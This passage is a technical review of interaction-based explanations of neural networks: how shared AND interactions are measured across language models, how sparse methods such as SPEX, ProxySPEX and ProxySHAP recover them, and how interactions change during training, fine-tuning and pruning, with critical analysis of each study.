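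A simple control would apply the joint method to a trained network paired with an untrained one. Any shared interactions would come from the method or the input, not from common learning. The plain AND interactions offer another check, because they involve no split and a given table of outputs determines them uniquely. Chen and colleagues found that networks agreed less on the plain AND interactions than on those from the joint method.

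### Agreement between language models

In June 2026, Lou and colleagues compared language models from several developers, including Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma, GLM and Phi. They used 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, and treated ten words in each prompt as input variables. For every pair of models, they chose a next word that both models ranked highly, then explained each model's score for that word. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and pushed the score in the same direction.

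Their main measure compares the net effect of the shared interactions, v_shared, with the net effect of the others, v_non:

$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|v_{\mathrm{shared}}(x)|}{|v_{\mathrm{shared}}(x)|+|v_{\mathrm{non}}(x)|}\right]$$

For pairs of the more advanced models, including pairs from different developers, κ ranged from 60.99% to 77.46%. Lou and colleagues describe this as more than two-thirds of the prediction score, although the low end of the range is below that. Older or weaker models, such as Falcon-7B and BERT-large, had lower values. The pattern was similar on both sets of prompts.

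However, most of each model's salient interactions were absent from the other model. Only 2 to 22 were shared, while 58 to 78 were not. Both 2 + 78 and 22 + 58 equal 80, which suggests that Lou and colleagues kept 80 interactions for every model. Two random selections of 80 would have about three interactions in common, and about half of those would have the same sign. The models with the fewest shared interactions are close to this simple chance level.

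κ can be high despite the low counts because it adds up effects before taking absolute values. Suppose a model has ten shared interactions of +0.5 each, 40 others of +0.2 and 30 others of −0.2. The shared ones add up to 5 and the others to 2, so κ is 71%. But the absolute effects of the others add up to 14, so the shared interactions account for only 26% of the total strength and 12.5% of the number. Lou and colleagues found this pattern in their models. The shared interactions were stronger, involved fewer words and were mostly positive, while the others largely cancelled.

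They interpret the unshared interactions as something like noise. Cancellation on the full input does not establish this, because a positive and a negative effect that belong to different sets of words no longer cancel when a word that is in only one of the sets is masked. In "not bad film", the −3 for "bad" cancels part of the 6 for "not" and "bad" together, but both effects are essential to how the classifier treats the phrase. The choice of next word may also explain part of the contrast. Both models gave the chosen word a high score, so some effects must raise that score in each model, and strong positive effects are the most likely to pass the threshold in both.

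The trend towards more agreement among advanced models has other possible explanations too. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in missing words within a text, so predicting the next word is an unusual task for them. This doesn't explain the result for Falcon-7B, which was trained to predict the next word. Some models may also agree because they are related. For instance, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B is a further-trained LLaMA model, so it is not independent of LLaMA3-8B.

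Zhang and colleagues avoided pairs of models that were so directly related. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with the distilled LLaMA model, and Phi-4 with a distilled Qwen model of 14 billion parameters. In both pairs, the proportion of interactions that the models shared was highest for single words and pairs of words. The researchers drew no strong conclusions about interactions of orders 8 to 10 because there were so few. They used an earlier procedure for extracting shared interactions, so repeating the comparison with interactions extracted separately for each model would help show how much of the agreement comes from the models rather than the procedure.

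### How independent the evidence is

Quanshi Zhang is an author of all five main studies in this section, and Siyu Lou is an author of three. The studies also share methods, software and some labelled data. Their agreement shows that the results hold across many networks when the same group applies similar procedures. Agreement between groups that made these choices independently would be stronger evidence.

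Three of the teams (Ren, Li and colleagues; Li and Zhang; and Chen and colleagues) have published their code, so others can check the calculations. Rerunning it would mainly confirm that it gives the reported numbers. A more informative replication would choose the variables and baseline values before seeing any outputs, include untrained networks and an order-two model, and report how well repeated analyses of one network agree. This is feasible with ten variables, since each input takes only 1,024 runs of the network. Lou and colleagues needed another 30 to 60 seconds per input to fit the interactions.

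## Measurements on long inputs

For a film review of a thousand words, the full table of outputs would have 2^1000 rows, or about 10^301. That is too many to compute, but if almost all the interactions are zero, a few thousand well-chosen masked inputs may be enough to find the nonzero ones. Most of the methods that attempt this come from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. They bear on the Shanghai group's claims because they come from outside that group and can test an explanation on masked inputs not used to fit it.

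### Recovering four effects from 14 queries

A query is one run of the network on one masked input. Suppose the invented film classifier reads "This is certainly not a bad film overall", and only "not", "bad" and "film" affect its output, with the same four AND effects as before. Eight words allow 256 masked inputs, but the search below needs only 14 queries. It is a simplified version of the algorithm in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

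| Words present | Output | Output minus effects already found | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | The starting value is 0 |
| all eight | 2.5 | 2.5 | At least one effect exists |
| This is certainly not | −1 | −1 | One lies within the first four words |
| This is | 0 | 0 | It needs a later word |
| This is certainly | 0 | 0 | It involves "not" |
| not | −1 | −1 | "not" has an effect of −1 |
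| This is certainly not a bad | 2 | 3 | Another lies within the first six words |
| This is certainly not a | −1 | 0 | It involves "bad" |
| bad | −3 | −3 | "bad" has an effect of −3 |
| This is certainly bad | −3 | 0 | The next effect needs more than these words |
| This is certainly not bad | 2 | 6 | It involves "not" and "bad" |
| not, bad | 2 | 6 | The pair has an effect of 6 |
| This is certainly not a bad film | 2.5 | 0.5 | Another effect involves "film" |
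| film | 0.5 | 0.5 | "film" has an effect of 0.5 |

The four effects add up to 2.5, the output on the full sentence, so the search stops. Finding each word of an interaction takes a binary search of about log₂ n queries, where n is the number of words in the text. Erginbas and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs on the order of s·d·log(n/d) queries to find s effects of at most d words each, which is close to the minimum. For 50 effects of up to three words in a 1,000-word text, that is roughly 1,300 queries, apart from a constant factor.

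The search relies on a remainder of zero meaning that no effects are left to find. If "film" had an effect of −2 instead of 0.5, the four effects would add up to zero, and the search would stop after two queries without finding any of them. Erginbas and colleagues therefore assume that no group of non-zero effects adds up to zero. Real networks also have many tiny effects, so the remainder would rarely be exactly zero. The team tested the algorithm on networks of relations from digital circuits and cell metabolism, where the effects are exact, and not on language models.

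### Choosing the masks in advance

In the search above, each query depends on the previous answers, so the network cannot run them all at once. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that chooses every masked input beforehand. If a researcher masks only some of the words, each measured interaction is a sum of several real ones. The simplest form of the method makes use of this summing, which an earlier section treated as a problem.

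The method sorts all the effects into such sums several times, using different masks each time. If few effects are non-zero, many sums contain only one non-zero effect. Once the algorithm has found an effect from one grouping, it subtracts that effect from the sums in the other groupings, which often leaves another effect alone in its sum.

The algorithm must also identify which words a lone effect involves. It repeats the queries with one more word masked. If the sum drops to zero, the effect involves that word. For the six-word review "Her acting never fails to impress", reduced to its four largest effects, two groups of four masked inputs separate the effects. Repeating these eight queries for each of the six words brings the total to 56, hardly fewer than the 64 in the full table.

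The method saves queries on longer inputs. With K non-zero effects among n variables, it needs on the order of K·n queries. If no effect involves more than t variables, it can mask many variables at once and needs only on the order of K·t·log n. This idea comes from group testing, which began as a way to screen soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples. In a simulation with 1,000 variables and 100 effects, the method recovered all the effects from roughly 100,000 queries.

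These guarantees assume that the non-zero effects fall on randomly chosen sets, but in language the effects cluster, because a word such as "not" takes part in many of them. Noise is the greater obstacle, because it grows with the order of an AND interaction. Several of the same researchers later reported that the method fails in practice for this reason.

### SPEX

The next method from Kang, Butler and colleagues, *SPEX* (2025), searches instead for Fourier terms, whose signs depend on whether an even or odd number of the words in a set is present. Each term is an average over outputs, which reduces noise. With a full table for ten variables, a Fourier term has 1/32 of the noise in one output.

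SPEX works in three steps:

1. It chooses 256 masked inputs according to a random pattern and computes the Fourier transform of their outputs. Each of the 256 results is a sum of true Fourier terms, and if few terms are large, many of these sums contain only one large term.
2. It repeats the 256 queries with some words switched from present to masked, or the reverse. This changes the sign of a term if the switched words include an odd number of the words in its set. Switching "not" reverses the sign of the term for "not" and "bad", whereas switching both words leaves it unchanged. The pattern of signs over many such repetitions identifies the set.
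3. It subtracts each term it has identified from the other sums that contain it and tries again, until it finds no more.

Switching one word at a time would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 words. Kang and colleagues instead choose the switches according to a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, so about 50 are enough. The code also tolerates some wrong signs, which small terms in the same sum can cause. The researchers set it up for terms of up to about five variables. They use three random patterns, which gives a total of about

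$$3\cdot 2^{b}\cdot 5\log_2 n$$

queries, where b = 8 gives the 256 inputs in each group. In practice, that meant 27,648 queries for 37 to 92 variables and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992. At 1,000 runs per second, the longest inputs take under a minute. For fewer than 15 variables, however, computing the whole table takes fewer queries than SPEX does.

### Predicting outputs on new masked inputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a small classifier of film reviews and on Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model that answered questions about a text. The questions came from HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from several articles, and DROP, where answers require counting or arithmetic. For each input, they drew 10,000 randomly masked versions and compared each explanation's predicted outputs with the network's actual outputs. The table gives the average R².

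| Variables | Number | Linear | Pairs | Triples | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in film reviews | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | 0.93 |
| | 256–511 | 0.62 | – | – | 0.76 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Words in DROP passages | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | 0.58 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | – | – | 0.55 |
| Sentences in HotpotQA articles | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
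| | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | 0.57 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 |

The linear column shows the Banzhaf value, an attribution that resembles the Shapley value but gives every masked input equal weight. The next two columns are Faith-Banzhaf indices, which fit AND terms of up to two or three variables by least squares. A dash means the index required too much computation.

This is stronger evidence than the R² of 0.997 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with ten variables. They reproduced outputs that they had already used to calculate the interactions, whereas a prediction about a new masked input can be wrong. AND interactions can match even a table of dice rolls, though no method could predict a new roll from the others. SHAP scored below zero on most of the longer inputs, which is worse than predicting the average. The values it assigns to the variables must add up to the full output,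 but that doesn't make them good predictors of outputs on heavily masked text.

The test is fully independent only on longer inputs. With 16 words, 21,504 queries could cover up to a third of all masked inputs, so some test cases may also have been used in the fit. With 32 words or more, the overlap is negligible.

Interactions clearly matter. On the longest reviews, SPEX used an average of 82 terms and still predicted better than a linear model with a separate weight for every word. It is less clear that interactions among more than two variables help. On inputs with 16 or more variables, wherever Kang and colleagues could fit a model limited to pairs, it scored within 0.05 of SPEX, and on HotpotQA with 32 to 63 sentences it did slightly better. Pairs therefore account for most of what SPEX can predict here. The August 2026 study of ten-variable inputs did not include a pairs model for comparison.

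The best evidence for larger interactions comes from short HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, where R² rose from 0.63 with pairs to 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with sets of four. There were enough queries to fit all these models well, so pairs scored lower because they are too simple for this task.

The fit also worsens as inputs get longer, and on the question-answering tasks SPEX leaves a third to a half of the variation unexplained in most length groups. The average number of terms it finds in reviews falls too, from 209 in those of 16 to 31 words to 82 in the longest. This is probably because each term becomes smaller and harder to detect with a fixed number of sums, not because longer reviews have a simpler effect on the classifier. The term count therefore depends partly on the search.

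### What random masks test

Random masking keeps each word with probability one half. For a 1,000-word text, 95% of the test inputs keep between 469 and 531 words. The held-out R² therefore measures how well an explanation predicts outputs on texts with about half the words missing. Such texts differ from most networks' training data, and they may reveal little about the full text the user asked about.

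Random masks also rarely test large AND interactions. An effect that needs five particular words is active in one out of 32 masked inputs. An effect that needs ten is active in one out of 1,024, so leaving it out would hardly lower R².

Kang and colleagues partly address this with a test that starts from the full input. For each explanation, they masked the r variables whose removal was predicted to change the output most, then measured the actual change. On long inputs, masking the variables chosen by SPEX changed the output more than masking those chosen by attributions. On HotpotQA, they also compared SPEX's strongest interactions with the sentences human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest interaction of order three consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. This agreement makes the explanation more plausible, but a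 language model can also answer from memory.

In another case, the researchers changed the trolley problem, a well-known ethical puzzle, so that the trolley was moving away from the people on the track. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX found negative effects for words in the last sentence, which says that the reader hasn't stretched before pulling the lever, and a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". The researchers therefore deleted that sentence, and accuracy rose to 20.8%. The sentence had caused some of the errors, but most had another cause.

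### Fewer queries with decision trees

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many queries on film reviews and image captions. The method runs the network on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict the network's output from the list of words present. It then extracts the Fourier terms of the trees, keeps the largest, and sometimes refits these to the original outputs. About 200 terms were as accurate as the full set.

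The interactions in a tree can be calculated from its leaves. For example, a tree for "not" and "bad" has four leaves, with outputs of 0 for neither word, −1 for "not" alone, −3 for "bad" alone and 2 for both. The leaf for "bad" alone contributes −3 to the AND effect of "bad" and +3 to that of the pair, which cancels the −3 when "not" is also present. Similarly, the leaf for "not" alone contributes −1 to the effect of "not" and +1 to that of the pair. The leaf for both words adds 2 to the pair's effect, bringing its total to 6.

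The method uses α·n·log₂ n queries, with α between 2 and 8. A 256-word review therefore takes 4,096 to 16,384 queries, compared with 35,328 for SPEX at its usual setting. Butler and colleagues tested the method on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. On 1,000 test masks per input, its predictions were about 15% to 25% better on average than those of LASSO, a linear model that sets many weights to zero. As the number of queries grew, the trees kept improving after LASSO had stopped. The main text and the appendix name different Llama models for the two question-answering tasks, so it is unclear which one the team used.

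Trees choose one word at a time, so they find an interaction easily only if some of its words also matter on their own or in smaller groups. Butler and colleagues checked this with the k largest Fourier terms, whose sets form the list 𝓕_k. For each set, they calculated the share of its words that can be removed to give another set in the list, and then averaged over the list:

$$\mathrm{DSR}=\frac1k\sum_{S\in\mathcal F_k}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf 1\big[S\setminus\{i\}\in\mathcal F_k\big]$$

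The empty set counts as 1. On 20 inputs from each of two tasks, the average was always above 80%, but this measure is generous because every single word scores 1 if the constant term is in the list. "Not bad film" scores 7/8 even though the Fourier term for "bad" is zero and the term for "not" and "bad" is the largest. Two other measures gave similar support. One of them is strict and requires every subset of a set to be in the list, and its score fell somewhat as the list grew.

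The method fails when the assumption is false. Butler and colleagues built a function from ten Fourier terms of five variables each, with no terms of fewer variables, and the trees predicted it poorly. Adding or removing any one of the five variables doesn't change the average output, so there is no basis for choosing it as a tree's first split.

### Few Fourier terms are not few AND effects

An AND interaction among d variables corresponds to 2^d Fourier terms of equal size, one for every subset of the variables. If "take", "it" and "easy" have a joint effect of 6 and no other effects, the Fourier description has eight terms of size 0.75. Every subset of the three words is important in that description, though the smaller subsets have no AND effect of their own. We would therefore expect the pattern that Butler and colleagues observed if a network's outputs consisted of AND and OR effects.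 The pattern is some evidence for describing outputs with these effects rather than with parity effects, because a large parity term could occur without large terms for its subsets.

The conversion in the other direction is

$$I(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}c(T)$$

where c(T) is the Fourier coefficient of the set T. A single Fourier term for five variables produces 31 AND effects, and the largest is 32 times the size of the term. The error in an estimated coefficient grows by the same factor. If all 82 terms from the longest reviews involved five variables and had no subsets in common, they would produce more than 2,500 AND effects. Most of the terms are probably smaller than that, but the figure of 82 is not directly comparable with the 10 to 79 salient interactions that Zhang and colleagues counted.

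For a closer comparison, Kang and colleagues (2024) computed all the AND interactions of three models with about 20 input variables each. They needed a few thousand of the roughly one million possible interactions to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly. That is a small fraction, but far too many for a person to read. The Shanghai group got smaller numbers because it used shorter inputs, included OR interactions as well, and removed what it regards as noise.

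### Tests by a third group

The Berkeley researchers masked every word or sentence instead of a selected ten, and chose their own outputs. They cite the Shanghai group's work as a reason to expect sparsity, but their results did not depend on its software or procedures. The two groups agree that a small fraction of the possible terms can describe much of a network's behaviour under masking. The fit was near-perfect in the ten-variable studies but not on long texts.

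A third group, based mainly in Munich and Warsaw, has since tested the approach with trees. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced ProxySHAP, which calculates interaction indices directly from the trees and can then correct for what the trees got wrong. If v̂ is the trees' prediction of the output v, every index φ in this family satisfies

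$$\varphi_S(v)=\varphi_S(\hat v)+\varphi_S(v-\hat v)$$

The first part is exact, and the second is a correction estimated from the same queries. The correction can make the result less accurate because its variance, for Shapley interactions among k of n variables, grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of queries. With 100 variables and interactions among three, it would need far more than 10,000 queries. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 variables.

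On 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an older regression method, and it also ran on inputs with more than 1,000 variables. For most of the datasets, the researchers could calculate the true indices, either from the full table of outputs for up to 25 variables or from the structure of the model. This checks the estimates better than any test on long text can. But an accurate Shapley interaction index does not have to predict outputs on new masked inputs, and it can be accurate even if the network has many interactions. In many of the tables, the explained model was a set of boosted trees, which favours a method that fits trees. ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of model, including CLIP, which compares images with captions. There the true values were unknown, so the researchers measured how the output changed as they inserted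 or deleted each explanation's top-ranked variables.

Two other studies use estimated interactions differently. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression that estimates Shapley values, which makes the estimates more accurate even for a user who wants only one score per variable. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses SPEX to choose interactions for a simpler model of tabular data. On regression tasks, these models ranked ahead of models built with two older selection methods, whether they included one interaction or six. This tests whether the interactions help predict the data, which an explanation of a network doesn't have to do.

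The software package *shapiq* (2024) contains seven algorithms for estimating Shapley interactions and seven for Shapley values. It also supplies exact interactions for 2,042 test cases, so developers can measure the error of a new method before they apply it to inputs too long for exact computation.

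## Interactions during training and after fine-tuning or pruning

The measurements so far come from finished networks. If interactions describe what a network learns, they should also change in a recognisable way as it improves, and again when it starts to overfit, meaning that it keeps improving on its training data but not on new data. Several studies have tracked interactions through training, fine-tuning and pruning. Quanshi Zhang co-authored all those discussed here, so the earlier caution about independence applies to them too.

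### Two phases of training

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* tracks classifiers of images, film reviews and three-dimensional objects on six datasets. At several points in training, the researchers added up the absolute effects of the salient interactions of each order. Before training, most of the total comes from medium-order interactions. In the early phase, the effects of medium- and high-order interactions shrink towards zero while those of low-order interactions grow. In the late phase, interactions of higher and higher order appear. This phase begins at about the time the gap between test and training loss starts to widen, the usual sign of overfitting.

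In their August 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a VGG-16 image classifier that they trained for 256 epochs, or passes through the data. After eight epochs, single patches and pairs of patches accounted for most of the interaction strength.

Ten variables form 10 single-variable sets but 252 sets of five, so if all effects had the same typical size, the five-variable effects would have about 25 times the total strength of the single-variable ones. Cheng and colleagues use this count as their model of an untrained network. They call the resulting shape, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, a spindle.

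Part of the early decline may come from how the researchers measured strength. In the 2024 study, an interaction counts as salient if its strength exceeds 3% of the average change in output between the full and the fully masked inputs. Suppose this change is 0.1 before training and 5 afterwards. The threshold then rises from 0.003 to 0.15, and an interaction whose effect stays at 0.01 disappears from the plot. The researchers also divided each order's strength by the average over all orders, so the curves show relative strength. Plots of unscaled effects with a fixed threshold would show how much the high-order interactions shrink.

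### A theory based on shrinking noise

The 2024 study also offers a mathematical explanation that treats learning on one input as a regression towards the finished network's outputs. Let y_S be the finished network's output when only the variables in S are present, and let w_T be the effect of the set T at an earlier point in training. The effects w_T are those that best reproduce y_S across all masked inputs.

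Without any obstacle, it would find the final interactions immediately. The researchers therefore assume that noise disturbs the trigger of each interaction, which would otherwise be exactly 1 or 0. They give this noise a variance of 2^|T|σ², so it doubles with every additional variable, and they assume that σ² falls as training proceeds. Because the noise averages to zero and is independent between interactions, the expected loss simplifies to

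$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\big(y_S-\sum_{T\subseteq S}w_T\big)^2\Big]+\sigma^2\sum_{T}2^{|T|}\,w_T^2$$

The first part is the ordinary squared error. The second is a penalty on large effects, which is 32 times as heavy for an interaction among five variables as for the constant term. While σ² is large, the best solution relies on low-order interactions. As σ² falls, it can also use higher-order ones, and when σ² reaches zero, it equals the finished network's interactions.

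For example, when "not" and "bad" are the invented film classifier's only variables, the regression gives the following effects, leaving out the constant. The last row contains the classifier's final effects.

| Noise σ² | "not" | "bad" | "not" and "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | −0.36 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | −1.65 | 3.53 |
| 0 | −1 | −3 | 6 |

At the highest noise level, the pair has only 16% of its final effect. The word "not" has a positive effect because it accounts for some of the pair's effect. So even in this theory, the network does not necessarily keep a simple interaction that it learns early.

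The preference for low orders comes mainly from the assumed noise. A lemma in the study motivates the factor of 2^|T| by showing that independent noise in the outputs adds up in an interaction. In the lemma, the noise on a trigger is the interaction's noise divided by w_T, but the next assumption sets the variance to 2^|T|σ² without that division. With the division, the extra term in the loss would be the same for every choice of effects, and the regression would not favour low orders. The researchers defend the exponential growth with earlier experiments on trained networks, so the assumption may still be a good description of how networks learn, but it doesn't follow from the output noise in the lemma.

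The theory makes two other important simplifications. Its regression fits the finished network's output on every masked input, whereas real training fits labels on mostly intact inputs. It also uses a steady fall in σ² to represent training time, without deriving that fall from the training algorithm. The theory explains little about the early phase. The researchers describe how the high-noise solution replaces the random initial interactions, but they do not derive the steps in between.

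### Predicted and observed curves

The researchers compared the theory's predicted distribution of interaction strength across orders with the observed distribution at several epochs in the late phase of training. The curves matched well for the image, text and three-dimensional object classifiers.

This test is weaker than a forecast. The calculation starts from the finished network's salient interactions, so the theory is bound to reproduce the end of training, and the researchers chose the σ² that gave the best match at each earlier epoch. The test could still have failed, because one adjustable number cannot fit every possible curve. It would have failed, for example, if medium-order interactions had returned before low-order ones were established. The result therefore supports the predicted sequence, but it cannot show when overfitting will begin. To predict that, the researchers would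 have to estimate how σ² falls in one network and use the estimate to predict the interactions of another.

Cheng and colleagues use a related model to separate interactions that generalise to new data from those that do not. It treats a network's interactions as a mixture of two distributions, one that decays with order for those that generalise and a spindle-shaped one for the rest. With four adjustable parameters, the model fits the strengths of positive and negative effects at every order. When the researchers added random noise to a trained network's weights, or altered its inputs to mislead it, the spindle grew and the decaying part changed little. They caution that the method describes only the overall trend, so individual interactions in either part may be exceptions.

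### Which interactions generalise?

The simplest way to measure generalisation is to compare average effects on training and test inputs. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this for three image classifiers and a small BERT model in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*. Their similarity score, which is 1 when all average effects are equal, fell as the order increased. But the average of a rare or unstable effect is hard to estimate from a limited number of inputs, so two random halves of the training data might also agree less at high orders. Comparing those halves would show how much of the decline comes from the difference between training and test data.

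In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues used a second network instead. They split the Tiny-ImageNet training images into two halves and trained a VGG-16 on each, so the second network's training data served as the first network's test data. They counted an interaction as generalisable if it was salient in both networks on the same input and had the same sign. They reasoned that a network trained on the test data contains only patterns that exist in that data.

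By this definition, more than 70% of the effect of single patches was generalisable, but only 32.75% of the effect of order-six interactions was. Over all orders, the generalisable share was 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones.

Some of the decline in overlap with order would occur by chance. There are only ten single patches, so if eight have a salient positive effect in each network, a random choice of eight would give an overlap of 80%. There are 210 sets of six patches, so if 20 are salient in each network, the chance overlap is about 10%, or about 5% if the signs must also match. The figure of 32.75% is well above this, so the networks probably do share some complex interactions. But the study used the same extraction procedure as for its pairs of language models, and that procedure may favour agreement.

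### Is sharing a sound measure of generalisation?

Two networks can share an interaction that is useless outside the dataset. If all the birds in both halves were blue, both networks could learn the colour shortcut described earlier, and it would pass the test for generalisability. The networks can also share an interaction that is an artefact of masking. A shared interaction is therefore at best evidence that a pattern extends to similar data.

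The opposite error may be more common, because two networks can learn different patterns that both work on new data. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that during overfitting, complex interactions that cancel each other out appear on only some inputs, which they called confusing samples. They identified these samples by the average order of the interactions on each test input, weighted by strength. Networks with similar accuracy had different confusing samples, even when they had the same architecture and training data.

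The researchers then varied one factor at a time. Pairs of networks with different parameters in the lower layers, which process the input first, had different confusing samples even when they were trained on the same data. Pairs with identical lower layers had more similar confusing samples, even though they were trained on separate sets of 1,000 images or 2,000 film reviews. In the image networks, sharing the first layer was enough to make the confusing samples similar. The parameters and architecture of the higher layers had much less effect on which samples were confusing.

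These results concern the average complexity of interactions on an input, not which particular interactions two networks share. Still, they suggest that a network's initial weights can affect its complex interactions more than its training data does. An interaction may therefore be missing from the second VGG-16 because of that network's initial weights. A simple control would be to train two networks on the same half of the data from different initial weights. If they also shared about a third of their effects at order six, the August 2026 result would reflect differences between training runs rather than a failure to generalise.

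### The interaction bottleneck

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict the two-phase pattern in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*. They report that networks represent low-order and high-order interactions strongly but middle-order ones weakly, and that this U-shaped curve appears early and persists throughout training. They found it in networks trained on images, text, three-dimensional objects and tabular data.

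Their measure of order is different. It considers two variables i and j together with a set S of other variables, called the context, and asks how much the presence of j changes the effect of i:

$$\Delta v(i,j,S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

The order m is the number of variables in the context, and the interaction of order m is the average of this quantity over all contexts of that size. In terms of AND interactions, it equals

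$$I^{(m)}(i,j)=\sum_{L\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{\binom{m}{|L|}}{\binom{n-2}{|L|}}\;I(L\cup\{i,j\})$$

The fraction is the probability that a random context of m variables contains all of L. A value of order m therefore mixes AND interactions among two to m + 2 variables. With no context, the value is the pair's AND interaction. With every other variable present, it is the pair's OR interaction with the sign reversed, if the OR formula applies to the whole output.

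A pair of variables can have a "high-order" interaction in this sense even if no AND interaction involves many variables. In "not bad film", the value for "not" and "bad" is 6 whether or not "film" is present. Now suppose a ten-word text has a single AND interaction of 6 among "take", "it" and "easy". The value for "take" and "it", averaged over contexts containing m of the other eight words, is 6m/8, so it grows steadily with the context and is largest when all the other words are present. A network can therefore have only low-order AND interactions and still be strong at the high end of Deng and colleagues' scale, so the two findings are compatible.

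Averaging explains the dip in the middle. With ten variables, there is one context of size zero and one of size eight, but 70 of size four, and averaging over those 70 cancels much of whatever varies between them. A table of independent random outputs would also give a U-shaped curve, with middle values about √70, or 8.4, times smaller than those at the ends.

Deng and colleagues use a similar argument about learning. They split each update of the network's parameters into parts that belong to interactions of different orders. If the gradients for individual contexts average to zero, the typical size of the part for order m is proportional to

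$$\frac{n-m-1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}}$$

For ten variables, this gives 9 with no context, 0.53 with five context variables and 1 with all eight. Deng and colleagues report checking the zero-average assumption empirically. To match the observed curves, they replaced n with a much smaller number, arguing that networks learn redundant features. The match therefore depends partly on an adjustable value. Comparing the curves with those of untrained networks would show how much of the U shape comes from learning and how much from averaging.

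### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has useful interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* examines supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model on example answers. The researchers fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on data about emotions, law or general instructions, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They compared each model's interactions before and during fine-tuning.

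Most removals happened in roughly the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions were mainly high-order, and their positive and negative effects almost cancelled. Few new interactions appeared in this period. Later, many high-order interactions emerged, again with effects that largely cancelled, while the gap between training and test losses grew. The few interactions that survived throughout were mostly low-order, and their effects kept strengthening.

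The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and rarely adds reliable interactions. But they also observed existing interactions getting stronger, and a model can learn a task this way. Counting new interactions misses this kind of learning.

The definitions also bias the comparison towards preserved interactions. An interaction counts as preserved only if it is salient at every checkpoint so far. If it falls below the threshold once and then returns, it counts as newly emerged from then on. Strong interactions are less likely to fall below the threshold, and they are also more likely to be salient in another model. This may partly explain why, in most cases, over half of the preserved effect was generalisable, compared with almost none of the removed effect.

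"Generalisable" has a different meaning here than in the August 2026 study. The second network is a language model with a different architecture. It was apparently fine-tuned on the same dataset as the first, since the researchers had no comparison for the dataset on which they fine-tuned only one model. Their test measures agreement between models. It does not show whether an interaction helps on new data, because two models could overfit to the same examples.

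In another test, the researchers calculated the probability of the correct next token from one group of interactions at a time. Preserved interactions gave a lower loss on test examples than removed ones, largely because of the cancellation. If the effects in a group add up to zero, the log odds are zero, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69, regardless of the individual effects. The calculation covers only the full input, and effects that cancel there can still affect the output when a word is missing.

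The researchers propose using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning. The usual method is to stop when the loss on held-out examples no longer improves, and checking this takes one run of the model per example. Computing the interactions among ten words takes 1,024 runs per example. The extra computation would be worthwhile if interactions gave an earlier warning or led to a better final model, but the researchers report no comparison of the two stopping rules. The short early stage also does not establish their suggestion that large fine-tuning datasets have little value. They would have to vary the amount of data to test that.

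### Pruning

Pruning removes parameters from a trained network to make it smaller. Often a large share can be removed without any loss of accuracy, but accuracy collapses when pruning goes further. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* tries to explain this pattern through interactions. The researchers pruned two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, in steps and counted an interaction as preserved if it remained salient with the same sign. They classed interactions of orders one to three as low-order and all others as high-order.

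| | Light pruning | Medium pruning | Heavy pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters removed, ResNet-56 | Up to 14.6% | Up to 39.7% | Up to 50.2% |
| Parameters removed, VGG-19 | Up to 59.8% | Up to 77.4% | Up to 99.2% |
| Accuracy | Stays near 92.1% | Falls to about 10.3% | Stays near 10.0% |
| Low-order strength preserved | 82% | 10% | 10% |
| High-order strength preserved | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of removed effects that cancel | 96% | 75% | – |

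The most interesting result is that lightly pruned networks lost about 70% of the original strength of their high-order interactions without becoming less accurate. With medium pruning, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing among ten classes. Almost any measure of what a network has learned would collapse at that point, so the loss of low-order interactions adds little information.

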